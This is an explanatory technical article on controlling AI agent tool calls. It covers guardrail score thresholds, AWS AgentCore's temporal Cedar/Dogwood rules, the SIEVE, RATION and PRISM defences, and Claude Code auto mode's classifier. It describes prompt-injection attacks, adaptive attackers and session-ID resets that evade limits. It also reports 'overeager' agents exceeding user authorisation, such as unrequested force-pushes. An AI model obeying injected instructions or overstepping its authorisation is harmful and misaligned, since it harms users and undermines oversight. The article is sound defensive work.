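The confidence score for sensitive data expresses how certain the model is that an item is present. That certainty can be too high, and AWS doesn't state how often detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Even a perfectly calibrated 0.8 would be the probability that an email contains a card number, not the probability that sending it does harm. Sending it could be legitimate, since the retailer's fraud team may need the card number.

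The retailer can make its own conversion by counting how many texts at each score turn out to be attacks. AWS's severity scores have only six values, so a short table is enough. The table below uses invented counts for 100,000 tickets. Each ticket leads to a $450 refund, which is assigned the ticket's score.

| Score | Honest tickets | Injected tickets | Share injected | Let the model read it? | Pay the refund? |
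|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98,001 | 5 | 0.005% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 | 900 | 5 | 0.6% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4 | 699 | 10 | 1.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | 250 | 20 | 7.4% | Yes | No |
| 0.8 | 40 | 25 | 38% | Yes | No |
| 1.0 | 10 | 35 | 78% | No | No |

A score of 0.8 here means a 38% chance of an injection. An administrator who took it to mean 80% would withhold tickets that the model should read.

If the same detector flags every score of 0.4 or more, it flags 90 injected tickets and 999 honest ones. Blocking all of those refunds saves money overall, but blocking the ones that score exactly 0.4 loses money, because blocking 699 honest refunds costs $6,990 and prevents only $4,500 of losses. The retailer should therefore start blocking at 0.6. It has to choose a threshold by looking at the calls just above it, because the average over all flagged calls includes the obvious attacks.

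These shares go out of date as the frequency of injections changes. If injections became ten times as common, the share at 0.4 would rise to about 13% and the retailer should block those refunds too. The shares also overstate the probability of harm, because some injections fail to change the agent's behaviour. More of them may fail against a newer model, so replacing the model can change the right threshold even if the detector stays the same.

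### Choosing a threshold in log-only mode

AWS recommends choosing the threshold on real traffic before the rule can block anything. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes this process:

1. The administrator adds the guardrail rule in log-only mode with a plausible threshold, such as 0.7. The engine evaluates it on every request, but only the active rules affect the decision.
2. The rule runs for days or weeks, and the administrator looks at the distribution of scores.
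3. The administrator compares the scores with the right answers. With a labelled set of harmless and malicious texts, this means calculating precision and recall at each threshold. Without one, people classify samples from the high scores (0.8 to 1.0), the low scores (0 to 0.2) and the uncertain middle (0.4 to 0.7).
4. The administrator enters the chosen threshold and makes the rule active. If it causes trouble, the administrator can return it to log-only mode without deleting it.

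AgentCore can also put the whole policy engine in log-only mode. That setting overrides the individual rules, so the $500 refund limit would no longer be enforced either. To test an injection rule on a live agent, the retailer should put only that rule in log-only mode.

The starting threshold may matter more than AWS suggests. AWS says in one place that the rule records a score for every request, but its list of metrics describes the score as coming from a rule that matched. If the list is right, a trial with the threshold at 0.7 collects no scores below 0.7. The retailer can avoid this by starting near zero, which does no harm while the rule blocks nothing.

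AWS's worked example ends by lowering a violence filter's threshold from 0.7 to 0.65. Both thresholds match only scores of 0.8 and 1.0, so the change has no effect.

During the trial, AgentCore counts how often the rule matched and how often it would have changed the decision. The second number, `LogOnlyDecisionFlips`, is more useful. If a suspicious ticket leads to a $900 refund, the injection rule matches, but the $500 limit already blocks the refund, so the decision doesn't flip. AWS treats a long run of zero flips as a sign that the rule won't block current traffic, but a detector that catches nothing would also produce zero flips. A high count is ambiguous too, because it includes both attacks and legitimate requests that the rule would block. In the first example, the retailer would see 1,089 flips, and somebody would have to read the texts to find out that 999 were mistakes.

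AgentCore tests each log-only rule separately against the active rules. If the retailer tries out three prompt-attack rules and all of them flag the same ticket, each records a flip, so adding the three counts would overstate how many calls the rules would block together. Some evaluations may also be incomplete, and AWS counts these separately so that an administrator can set an alarm.

Sampling real traffic works well for finding false denials but badly for finding misses. In the invented table, 98,911 tickets score 0 or 0.2, and ten of them are injected. A random sample of 1,000 of these tickets would have about a 90% chance of containing no injected ones. To measure recall, the retailer needs a set of known attacks, including attacks in the languages and formats that its customers use. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of attack in the set.

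Log-only mode also can't show what happens after a denial, because the call still goes through. If the call were denied, the agent might give up, ask the customer for more information or try another tool.

### When the same text gets different scores

Another problem with a sharp threshold is that the same text can fall on either side of it. The gateway blocked the Japanese sentence in three of Jinno's four attempts. Four attempts are too few to estimate how often this happens, but if each attempt had an independent 75% chance of being blocked, someone who sent the same text five times would have a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of getting it through at least once.

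The retailer can reduce this risk by scoring each ticket once and reusing the score when the same text arrives, but a sender can still get a new score by changing a word. Scoring each ticket several times and using the highest score would catch more attacks, but it would also flag more legitimate tickets and cost more.

Scores can also differ by language. In an earlier test, Jinno compared five hostile sentences in Japanese with English equivalents, and the content filter scored the Japanese version lower in four pairs. "People like you do not deserve respect" scored 0.6 as an insult in English and 0.2 in Japanese, so a rule that blocks scores above 0.2 would stop only the English version. A prompt attack got the same scores in both languages. These examples are too few to show how the detectors perform in Japanese generally, but they are a good reason to examine the trial's results separately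 for each language.

### SIEVE's risk score for each tool

The cost rule keeps the score and the cost of a mistake separate. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, combine them in one number. Before work begins, a model turns the user's request into a graph of expected tool calls and the expected source of each argument. Ordinary code then compares each proposed call with the graph. If the tool and every argument match, the call runs. If something differs or the code can't determine the right value, SIEVE calculates an alignment score:

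*S*_align = 0.1*S*_sem + 0.7*S*_causal + 0.1*S*_prov + 0.1(1 − *S*_risk).

All four signals range from 0 to 1:

| Signal | What it represents | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *S*_sem | Similarity between the user's request and the agent's stated reason for the call | A small language model turns both texts into vectors, and code compares their directions |
| *S*_causal | Whether the task needs this call | A language model's judgement |
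| *S*_prov | Reliability of the source behind the call | A fixed value in the tests, though a deployed system could update it from past decisions |
| *S*_risk | Harm that a wrong approval could do | A fixed table with one value per tool |

SIEVE runs the call if the score is at least 0.8, blocks it if the score is 0.5 or less, and asks the user in between. In the risk table, reading a file has a value of 0.1, sending an email 0.5, changing a password 0.9, and sending money 1.0, whether the transfer is $1 or $10,000. Liang and colleagues set these values in advance and don't derive them from recorded losses.

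If the other three signals are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, they contribute 0.76 to the total. For a money transfer, the risk term adds nothing, so the total stays at 0.76 and SIEVE asks the user. For reading a file, the risk term adds 0.09, which raises the total to 0.85, and the call runs.

The effect of risk is small, however. The formula can be rearranged so that a call runs only if

0.1*S*_sem + 0.7*S*_causal + 0.1*S*_prov ≥ 0.7 + 0.1*S*_risk.

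The requirement therefore rises from 0.71 for reading a file to 0.80 for sending money. In the retailer's example, the cost rule set the limits at 50% for tickets and 2.2% for refunds. SIEVE's numbers can't be compared with those percentages, because Liang and colleagues describe the score as an operational signal, not a calibrated probability. But with a weight of 0.1, the model's judgement of whether the task needs the call usually decides the outcome.

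Tests with parts of the score removed support the same conclusion. With Kimi K2 as the agent on AgentDojo, 0.53% of attacks succeeded against the full system. Removing the model's judgement raised the rate to 4.95%, while removing the risk term or either of the other signals had a smaller effect.

On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V3.1, SIEVE reduced average attack success from 12.0% to 0.3%. Task completion rose from 81.7% to 86.4% under attack, but fell from 89.7% to 87.6% without attacks. AgentLure is a harder test, in which the injected text looks like information the task needs. SIEVE reduced attack success on it from 33.1% to 5.9% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without attacks, the agent completed 97.5% of tasks with SIEVE and 100% undefended. When another model rewrote the attacks with knowledge of SIEVE's scoring rules, 7.5% succeeded. Each attack was rewritten only once, so a persistent attacker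 might do better.

These results cover the whole system, including the graph, so they are good evidence for SIEVE as a whole but not for its particular risk values. A simulated user answered the system's questions. In all nineteen attacks that succeeded in the main AgentLure test, the user had told the agent to follow a document or message whose genuine contents the attacker had completely replaced. No threshold would have distinguished the false instructions from the real ones.

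### RATION's limits from past behaviour

A 2004 report to the US government proposed measuring the risk of each access and setting a limit on the total. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) takes up this proposal, but keeps several totals and compares each with its own limit instead of calculating a single risk score.

Some limits come from the user's request. If an employee asks for a $40 refund on order 12345, a model can turn that into rules on the order and the amount. Other limits come from records of similar tasks. For each type of task, RATION records which tools past runs used, how many calls each run made, how many of those calls changed data or contacted a third party, and how many tokens the agent used. A language model uses each tool's description to determine whether its calls count as changes or outside contact.

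Let *n* be the total so far for one of these three quantities, and *d* the amount that the proposed call would add. RATION holds the call if

*n* + *d* > θ,

where θ is normally the 95th percentile of the past runs. If 95% of refund tasks needed at most four calls that changed data or contacted someone, RATION holds the fifth. It then asks the agent to reread the user's request, and raises the limit by half, to six. If the agent proposes the call again, it can run. Breaking a rule from the user's request or using a tool outside the list leads to a denial instead.

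Setting each limit at the 95th percentile fixes its false-positive rate in advance at about one ordinary run in twenty. If attacks are rare, nearly all the pauses will interrupt legitimate work. This is acceptable because a pause is only a minor disruption, but for the same reason, these limits stop an attack only if the agent decides not to continue.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks, including DTap and ASB. DTap covers 14 areas of work and uses attacks developed by an automated attacker, while ASB covers ten professional roles.

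| Benchmark and agent model | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed under attack, before and after | Tasks completed without attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap, GPT-5.4 | 38.7%, 16.5% | 65.7%, 69.1% | 80.7%, 80.4% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4.1 | 53.7%, 1.4% | 55.1%, 57.3% | 68.3%, 63.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 62.5%, 0.0% | 58.2%, 76.9% | 86.0%, 83.6% |
| ASB, GPT-4.1 | 46.8%, 0.0% | 47.5%, 59.0% | 77.8%, 80.0% |

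In DTap's customer-service tasks, the closest match to the support agent, attack success fell from 40.6% to 4.0%. The DTap results are the most informative because the other benchmarks used GPT-4.1, an old model that is easy to mislead. Du and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 partly because GPT-5.4 resisted nearly every attack on AgentDyn and AgentDojo without any defence. Only 0.2% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, compared with 62.5% against GPT-4.1. The probability of harm after an alarm about the same text can therefore differ greatly depending on the agent's model.

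Most of RATION's protection comes from ordinary scope rules. Du and colleagues added its parts one at a time:

| Rules in force | Attack success, DTap telecoms tasks | Attack success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Limits from the user's request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Those limits and the tool list | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| All rules, including the limits on calls and tokens | 6.4% | 1.4% |

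The limits on calls and tokens stopped no further attacks in the telecoms tasks. They helped on AgentDyn, but task completion when there were no attacks fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. Choosing a different percentile changed attack success by less than one percentage point.

Attackers who adapted to RATION raised their success rate in the telecoms tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. They did so through a part of the agent's configuration that RATION assumes they can't change. Once Du and colleagues protected that part, the rate fell to 1.2%, even against new attacks.

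RATION needs records of normal work, which a newly deployed agent doesn't have. Du and colleagues tried generating artificial requests and recording how the agent handled them. Attack success stayed about the same, but on ASB the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80.0% to 48.3%. A retailer with a new agent could instead collect its first records in log-only mode, as long as somebody removes any attacks from them.

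Its counts also treat a $5 refund and a $500 refund as equally risky unless the employee's request sets a limit. Du and colleagues expect developers to add measures that suit their field. For the support agent, the obvious measure is the total amount refunded.

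## How can earlier calls and warnings change a later decision?

To limit the total amount refunded, the policy engine needs data on earlier refunds. Some limits on disclosure also depend on earlier calls. Suppose the retailer adds a tool called `read_fraud_file`, which returns confidential notes on suspected fraud. The support agent may read the notes and may email customers, but it shouldn't email a customer after reading them.

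A rule based only on the current call *c* computes a decision *d(c)*, so it can't deny an email only when the agent has already accessed the fraud file. If it allows both calls, it allows them in any order, so the retailer would have to ban one of them altogether. A rule that also uses the history *h* computes *d(h, c)*. It can allow an email when *h* is empty and deny the same email when *h* includes access to the fraud file. AgentGuard's rules work this way, and the LivePI defence and ToolFence also take earlier steps into account.

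AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives two similar cases. In one, an agent looks up a customer's account and then transfers money to a different account. In the other, it places a series of orders that each stay below the approval threshold.

### Dogwood's temporal conditions

Dogwood, the language behind AgentCore's guardrail conditions, can also test what an agent did earlier. AWS released it as open source in August 2026. A rule for the fraud file could read:

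```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway identifier>"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___read_fraud_file"::response{
      eventResource: resource
    }
}
unless { context.input.to like "*@retailer.example" };
```

After the agent has read a fraud file, it can email only the retailer's own staff for the next 24 hours. The condition refers to events, which the engine records as the agent works. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes three kinds:

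| Event | When the engine records it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | For each authorised request | The arguments |
| `response` | When the tool returns successfully | The arguments and the output |
| `error` | When a policy denies the call or the tool fails | The arguments |

Cedar still evaluates one request at a time. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that Dogwood translates each temporal condition into a field in the request's context. When the agent proposes sending an email, Dogwood's interpreter searches the session's events for a fraud file and fills in the field. Cedar then reads the field as it would an amount.

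Dogwood has four standard operators for questions about history:

| Operator | What it finds | Possible use for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly` | Whether an event happened within a period | Has the agent read a fraud file? |
| `count_within` | How many times it happened | Has the agent made more than three refunds this hour? |
| `count_distinct_within` | How many different values occurred | Has it refunded more than five different orders? |
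| `sum_within` | The total of a field | Has it refunded more than $2,000? |

AWS defines these operators as shorthand for longer formulas in metric first-order temporal logic, a notation for stating which events happened and how long ago. AgentCore's documentation gives counts and sums in the longer form. It also uses `since`, which tests whether a condition has held ever since an earlier event.

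### A rule with an approval, a total and a score

The $500 limit left the customer with the faulty $700 washing machine without a refund. The retailer could permit larger refunds after a manager's approval. Suppose it adds a tool called `request_approval`, which sends an order number and an amount to a manager and returns the answer. Suppose also that `issue_refund` now takes a note for the customer. One rule can then combine the approval, a running total and a guardrail score:

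```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway identifier>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") && principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
  principal.hasTag("status") && principal.getTag("status") == "trained" &&
  context.input.amount > 0 && context.input.amount <= 1000
}
when temporal {
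  (formerly within 30m
    AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___request_approval"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.order: context.input.order,
      input.amount: context.input.amount,
      output.approved: true
    })
  && (exists (refunded: Long). (
    (sum refund for (refund: Long), (moment: Timepoint). where (
      formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___issue_refund"::request{
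          eventResource: resource,
          input.amount: refund
        } && tp(moment)
      )
    )) == refunded && refunded <= 2000
  ))
}
unless guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::SensitiveInformation(
    ["CREDIT_DEBIT_CARD_NUMBER"], [context.input.note])
  .maxConfidenceScore()
  .greaterThan(decimal("0.5"))
};
```

The first temporal condition checks for a manager's approval within the past 30 minutes. The model can ask for approval, but it can't write the tool's output. The approval must match both the order and the amount. In a similar rule that AWS published for a bank, the approval must match the disputed charge but not the amount, so approval of a small refund would also cover a larger one on the same charge.

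The second condition adds up the session's refunds, including the one the engine is deciding. If the agent has already requested refunds of $1,500, a $700 refund brings the total to $2,200, which doesn't satisfy the rule. The `amount > 0` condition on refunds matters here too, because a negative refund could lower the total. The last clause withdraws the permission if the note appears to contain a card number.

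This is a permit rule, so the older rule still allows refunds of $500 and $200 on the same washing machine without approval. To stop that, the retailer needs a forbid rule that adds up the refunds on each order and blocks any refund that takes the total above $500 unless a manager has approved it. The retailer should also check for card numbers in a separate forbid rule that covers refunds of any size.

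The rule also lets the agent use one approval twice. If a manager approves $700 for order 12345, the agent could refund $700 on that order, then do it again ten minutes later. AWS shows how to limit each approval to one refund with a `since` condition, which checks that no refund has been completed since the approval. This works if the agent makes one call at a time.

### When several calls arrive at once

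Agents can propose several calls at the same moment. InfoQ describes a trace that AWS published to show what can go wrong. An agent requests three transfers of $2,000 before any of them has finished, and a policy limits the total to $5,000. The result depends on which events the policy adds up:

| Transfer | Total of earlier responses | Decision | Total of requests, including this one | Decision |
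|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

When the policy sums responses, all three transfers go through and $6,000 leaves the account, because no transfer has returned a response for the policy to count when the engine makes its decisions. Changing one word makes the policy sum requests instead, and then only $4,000 leaves the account.

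Summing requests works only if the engine records each one before it decides the next. AgentCore handles only one authorisation request per session at a time, according to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). A retailer that builds its own engine on several servers would need a similar safeguard, because two servers could otherwise read the same total and each allow a refund.

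The one-use approval has the same weakness as the sum of responses. It has to check for completed refunds, because a rule that checked for refund requests would count the current one and deny it. Two simultaneous $700 refunds could therefore both pass on one approval. The retailer could also require that there has been exactly one refund request on that order in the past 30 minutes. That would stop the duplicate, but if a refund failed for a technical reason, the agent would have to wait 30 minutes to try again.

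AWS advises counting attempts for caps and rate limits, and testing outcomes for prerequisites such as approvals. But its documentation is inconsistent about whether a denied call counts as an attempt. The authoring guide says that the engine records a `request` event for each authorised request, while the article on the bank's rules says that denied refunds also count towards the limit. If they do, a misled model that proposes a $5,000 refund would use up the session's refund limit, and the engine would then block legitimate refunds. The retailer can check this by submitting a test refund that the policy denies.

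### Counting calls in Strands Agents

Strands Agents, AWS's open-source toolkit for building agents, lets plain Cedar rules use a simple form of history. Before each call, it adds a field called `call_count` to the request. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* gives this example:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
) when { context.session.call_count < 5 };
```

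The count increases only when a call succeeds, so it can fail in the same way as a sum of responses. If the model proposes ten emails and the toolkit checks all ten before the first one succeeds, the count is zero at every check and all ten emails go out. A developer can avoid this by making the agent run its calls one at a time, or by adding to the count when the toolkit allows a call.

A limit that counts only successful calls also doesn't restrict failed ones. If the mail server is down, the agent can keep trying without reaching the limit. The advantage is that failed calls don't use up an honest agent's allowance. The count also survives when the application restarts and reloads the session.

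The exact limit needs a test too. According to the comment beside the example, the toolkit denies the fifth email. But if the count starts at zero and includes only earlier successes, the count is only four at the fifth check, and the email goes out.

### Which calls belong to the same session

AgentCore checks temporal conditions against the events of one session only. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the calling application chooses a session ID and sends it with each request. AgentCore combines the ID with the user's identity, so two employees who use the same ID still have separate histories.

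A new ID starts with an empty history, so a caller who can choose the ID can reset the $2,000 total at any time. AWS warns that such limits are not a security control against a determined caller. The retailer should set the ID in its own code, where neither the model nor a customer's ticket can change it.

The retailer also has to decide how long a session lasts. If each ticket has its own session, the agent can refund up to $2,000 per ticket, however many tickets it handles. AWS confirms that a rule can't add up calls across sessions, so the retailer would have to keep a daily total of refunds in its order system. AgentCore's per-user rate limits apply across sessions, but they cover requests, tokens and connection time, not money.

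AWS's article says that the gateway creates a new session ID when a request lacks one, but its documentation says that the gateway doesn't and that the request fails. If every call got a new ID, each email would have an empty history and the fraud-file rule would never block anything.

History can also disappear during a task. When an administrator adds or changes a temporal rule, AgentCore ends the active sessions, and the next session starts with no history. If the application continues the same conversation, the model may still have the fraud file in its context after the restriction has gone. The same can happen after 24 hours, when AgentCore deletes the event. The application should start a new conversation whenever it starts a new session.

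### Keeping and checking the history

A rule about history is only as reliable as the event log. AWS offers Dogwood's reference interpreter for exploring and testing the language, not for production. According to InfoQ, anyone who runs their own version needs trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation of customers' histories. They also need to decide how long to keep the log, because it can contain sensitive data. For the support agent, each `read_ticket` response could put a customer's message in the log.

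AgentCore records a response in the log shortly after the call finishes, so if the agent requests the refund immediately after the approval, the engine may not find the approval and may deny the refund. AWS advises waiting for the first call to finish before making one that depends on it.

A longer log can also make each decision slower. AgentCore limits each condition to 24 hours of history, each rule to three temporal operators and each engine to 25 temporal rules. It reports the time it spends on temporal rules as a separate metric, so the retailer can measure the delay in its own sessions.

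Using temporal conditions also means losing Cedar's formal analysis, so AWS's tool for comparing two versions of a policy can't check them. AWS built Dogwood as a separate language for this reason. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives policy comparison as one reason for using Cedar in NVIDIA's sandbox for agents.

The loss matters because rules about history are easy to get wrong. AWS's article describes a banking agent that should lose the right to trade after 15 minutes without contact from an adviser. The rule it prints instead permits trades *unless* the adviser has been in contact within 15 minutes. Another rule should limit the total value of trades to $60,000, but it adds up a field from requests for market prices.

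Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview in December 2026, may restore some of the analysis. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that a language model drafts the rules and automated reasoning then looks for conflicts and for ways around the agent's limits. Teams can also see which recorded calls a new rule would have blocked. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson says that the service checks every order in which an agent could call its tools and supports rules that depend on earlier steps. But the analysis assumes that tools correctly report what they did, so it wouldn't reveal that `request_approval` had wrongly returned `true`. Some checks also end without an answer.

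Developers can also prove that the engine itself works correctly. *Tether* (2026) presents an agent policy engine that tracks earlier actions and has a formally verified design. As with Cedar, such proofs can't show that the administrator wrote the right rule.

### Turning warnings into session risk

Dogwood's conditions mostly test facts about earlier calls. A system can also remember a guardrail's warnings and restrict the agent as they accumulate. Li (2026), in *OpenClaw PRISM*, describes a security layer that does this for OpenClaw. PRISM first checks text for suspicious patterns. If a tool's result looks suspicious, a small language model can examine it too. Detections add to a risk score for the session, which has three main effects:

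1. At low risk, PRISM adds a warning to the prompt that tells the model not to follow instructions in fetched content.
2. At higher risk, it blocks tools that an administrator has classified as high-risk.
3. At still higher risk, it stops the agent from starting sub-agents, which are helper agents that take on part of the work.

The warning only influences the model, while the other two restrictions are enforced. Risk expires after a set time. If the language model fails to respond, PRISM adds a limited amount of risk instead of blocking the call, which is a compromise between failing open and failing closed.

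Suppose that each suspicious ticket adds 30 points for one hour, and that PRISM warns at 20 points, blocks refunds at 50 and blocks sub-agents at 80. With these invented numbers, a morning could go as follows:

| Time | What happens | Risk | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | First suspicious ticket | 30 | Warning |
| 9:20 | Second suspicious ticket | 60 | Warning, no refunds |
| 9:40 | Third suspicious ticket | 90 | Warning, no refunds, no sub-agents |
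| 10:00 | First ticket's points expire | 60 | Warning, no refunds |
| 10:20 | Second ticket's points expire | 30 | Warning |
| 10:40 | Third ticket's points expire | 0 | None |

No single ticket was suspicious enough to block a refund, but two within an hour were. Expiry lets the agent return to normal work, but PRISM can then miss an attack whose warning signs are far enough apart.

Li tested PRISM on 80 handwritten cases, 44 of them attacks, and describes the results as preliminary. The percentages Li reports correspond to these counts:

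| Configuration | Attacks blocked, of 44 | Harmless cases blocked, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| No PRISM | 0 | 0 |
| Text patterns only | 18 | 8 |
| PRISM's plugin, without the language model | 20 | 7 |
| Plugin with the language model | 24 | 5 |
| Full PRISM | 42 | 5 |

Full PRISM blocked 95.5% of the attacks and 13.9% of the harmless cases. But the increase from 24 to 42 blocked attacks came entirely from 18 cases of tool misuse, such as calls to forbidden tools, which ordinary access rules blocked without any risk score. In the other cases, PRISM blocked 24 of 26 attacks and 5 of 21 harmless cases, or 24%. Li planned a test with the session risk removed but reports no result for it, so these figures don't show whether accumulating risk helps. The language model made some checks slow. Half of the cases took less than two milliseconds, but the slowest 5% took almost 16 seconds or longer.

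A false alarm does more harm under session risk, because it can restrict the whole session instead of one call. Suppose an employee's session covers 50 honest tickets and the detector wrongly flags 1% of such tickets. If one warning is enough to block refunds, the chance of a false block during the session is 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If it takes two warnings, the chance falls to about 9%, and letting warnings expire would reduce it further.

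Dogwood rules can cause the same problem. AWS documents one that forbids transfers for three minutes after the engine has denied a balance lookup. The rule matches an `error` event, which also covers tool failures, so a broken lookup service would block transfers even if nobody had done anything suspicious.

A separate session for each ticket would confine a false alarm to that ticket, but the system could no longer connect suspicious tickets from the same sender. PRISM keeps separate scores for conversations and sessions, so that unrelated sessions on the same channel don't share risk. The retailer could similarly keep a score for each customer account. A customer who quotes a fraudulent email would then not delay other customers' refunds.

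## Can a model's judgement serve as the permission?

In PRISM and in AgentCore's guardrail rules, a model supplies a warning or a score, and an administrator's rules determine what happens to the call. Other systems give a model the proposed call and some record of what the user asked for, and the model's verdict determines whether the call runs. Claude Code's auto mode does this for most shell commands, and Google offers a similar check for business agents.

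### Approval fatigue

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running most commands or editing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve many requests stop reading them closely. Anthropic says the share had reached 97% by August.

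Most commands are safe, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But many users avoid the approval prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. For these users, the alternative to a model's judgement is no review.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's documentation gives a fixed order of checks, with a few exceptions for sensitive files and commands:

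1. Claude Code applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules.
2. If no rule settles the matter, it allows actions that only read data and edits to files inside the project. The user can review and undo those edits with version control.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores broad allow rules such as `Bash(python*)`, which would let most shell commands skip the third step. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` still apply. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let a destructive argument through unchecked, and offers a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier, which adds some delay.

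The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In stage 1 it answers yes or no in a single token, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, stage 2 gives the model the same input again and asks it to reason before it answers. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the sets of actions that each stage would block. Claude Code blocks only

*B*₁ ∩ *B*₂,

so stage 2 can lift a block but can't add one.

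The classifier follows rules written in ordinary English. More than twenty default rules block actions such as destroying data or sending it outside the organisation. Users and administrators can add their own at three levels, and an explicit request from the user forms a fourth level.

| Level | Effect |
|---|---|
| `hard_deny` | Blocks the action even if the user asked for it |
| `soft_deny` | Blocks the action unless an exception or an explicit request covers it |
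| `allow` | Makes an exception to a `soft_deny` rule |
| Explicit request | Lifts a remaining soft block if the user described the exact action |

Asking the agent to clean up a repository doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. No request can lift a `hard_deny` rule, but the rule still depends on the model recognising the action. The softer levels give an organisation limited control because a developer can add an exception that overrides the organisation's `soft_deny` rule.

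### What the classifier receives

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions, but not the agent's prose or tool results.

The prose could mislead the classifier, since an agent might write that the user had approved a deletion when the user had only mentioned the files. Tool results could contain a prompt injection, such as Anthropic's example of a file containing instructions to send passwords to a website. The classifier never receives the file, but it does receive the agent's attempt to send the passwords, which doesn't match anything the user requested. This separation is stricter than MetaPermit's, where the judging model also reads tool results. A separate detector scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to suspicious ones.

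Withholding tool results from the classifier also removes useful evidence. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a query or invented it. Anthropic accepted this weakness after testing other inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given tool calls alone, but it also blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

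The same inputs would work poorly for the retailer's support agent. The employee asks the agent to work through the tickets and never mentions a particular refund. The reason for each refund is in a ticket, which is a tool result. A classifier that doesn't receive the tickets would have to either block every refund or treat the general instruction as consent to all of them.

### What follows a denial

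When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, an unattended run ended at that point. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

A user can approve a blocked action in the conversation, but only by naming both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't lift the block, because it leaves out the branch. The approval normally covers one action. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

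Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish anything. The classifier treats such a message as a reason to block, but Claude Code doesn't store it as a rule, so the limit may be lost when Claude Code shortens the transcript of a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. The first set, used to measure false denials, contained ordinary tool calls from Anthropic employees. The second contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the organisation.

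| Test set | Measure | Stage 1 alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage 2 removes most false denials but also lifts some correct blocks. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 calls, stage 2 prevents about 809 false denials and lets through about one more dangerous call. By the cost rule, stage 2 is worth having unless a miss is at least about 780 times as bad as a false denial. Most coding mistakes plausibly fall below that threshold, but deleting a production database may not.

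Even at 0.4%, false denials are common in long sessions. If the errors are independent, a session with 100 such calls has a 33% chance of at least one. Most false denials only make the agent retry, because it can continue after a denial.

The 17% figure corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, and a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since made Sonnet 5 the default classifier, so the current rate may be different.

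Anthropic's explanation of the misses matters more than the exact rate. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it accepted a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried different instructions to correct this but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

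Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of important infrastructure. It presents the 17% as a clear improvement for people who had turned the prompts off, but as arguably worse for people who read every prompt.

### People and auto mode compared

Anthropic published several new tests when it made auto mode the default on most plans in August 2026. The largest compared the classifier with human reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

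| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
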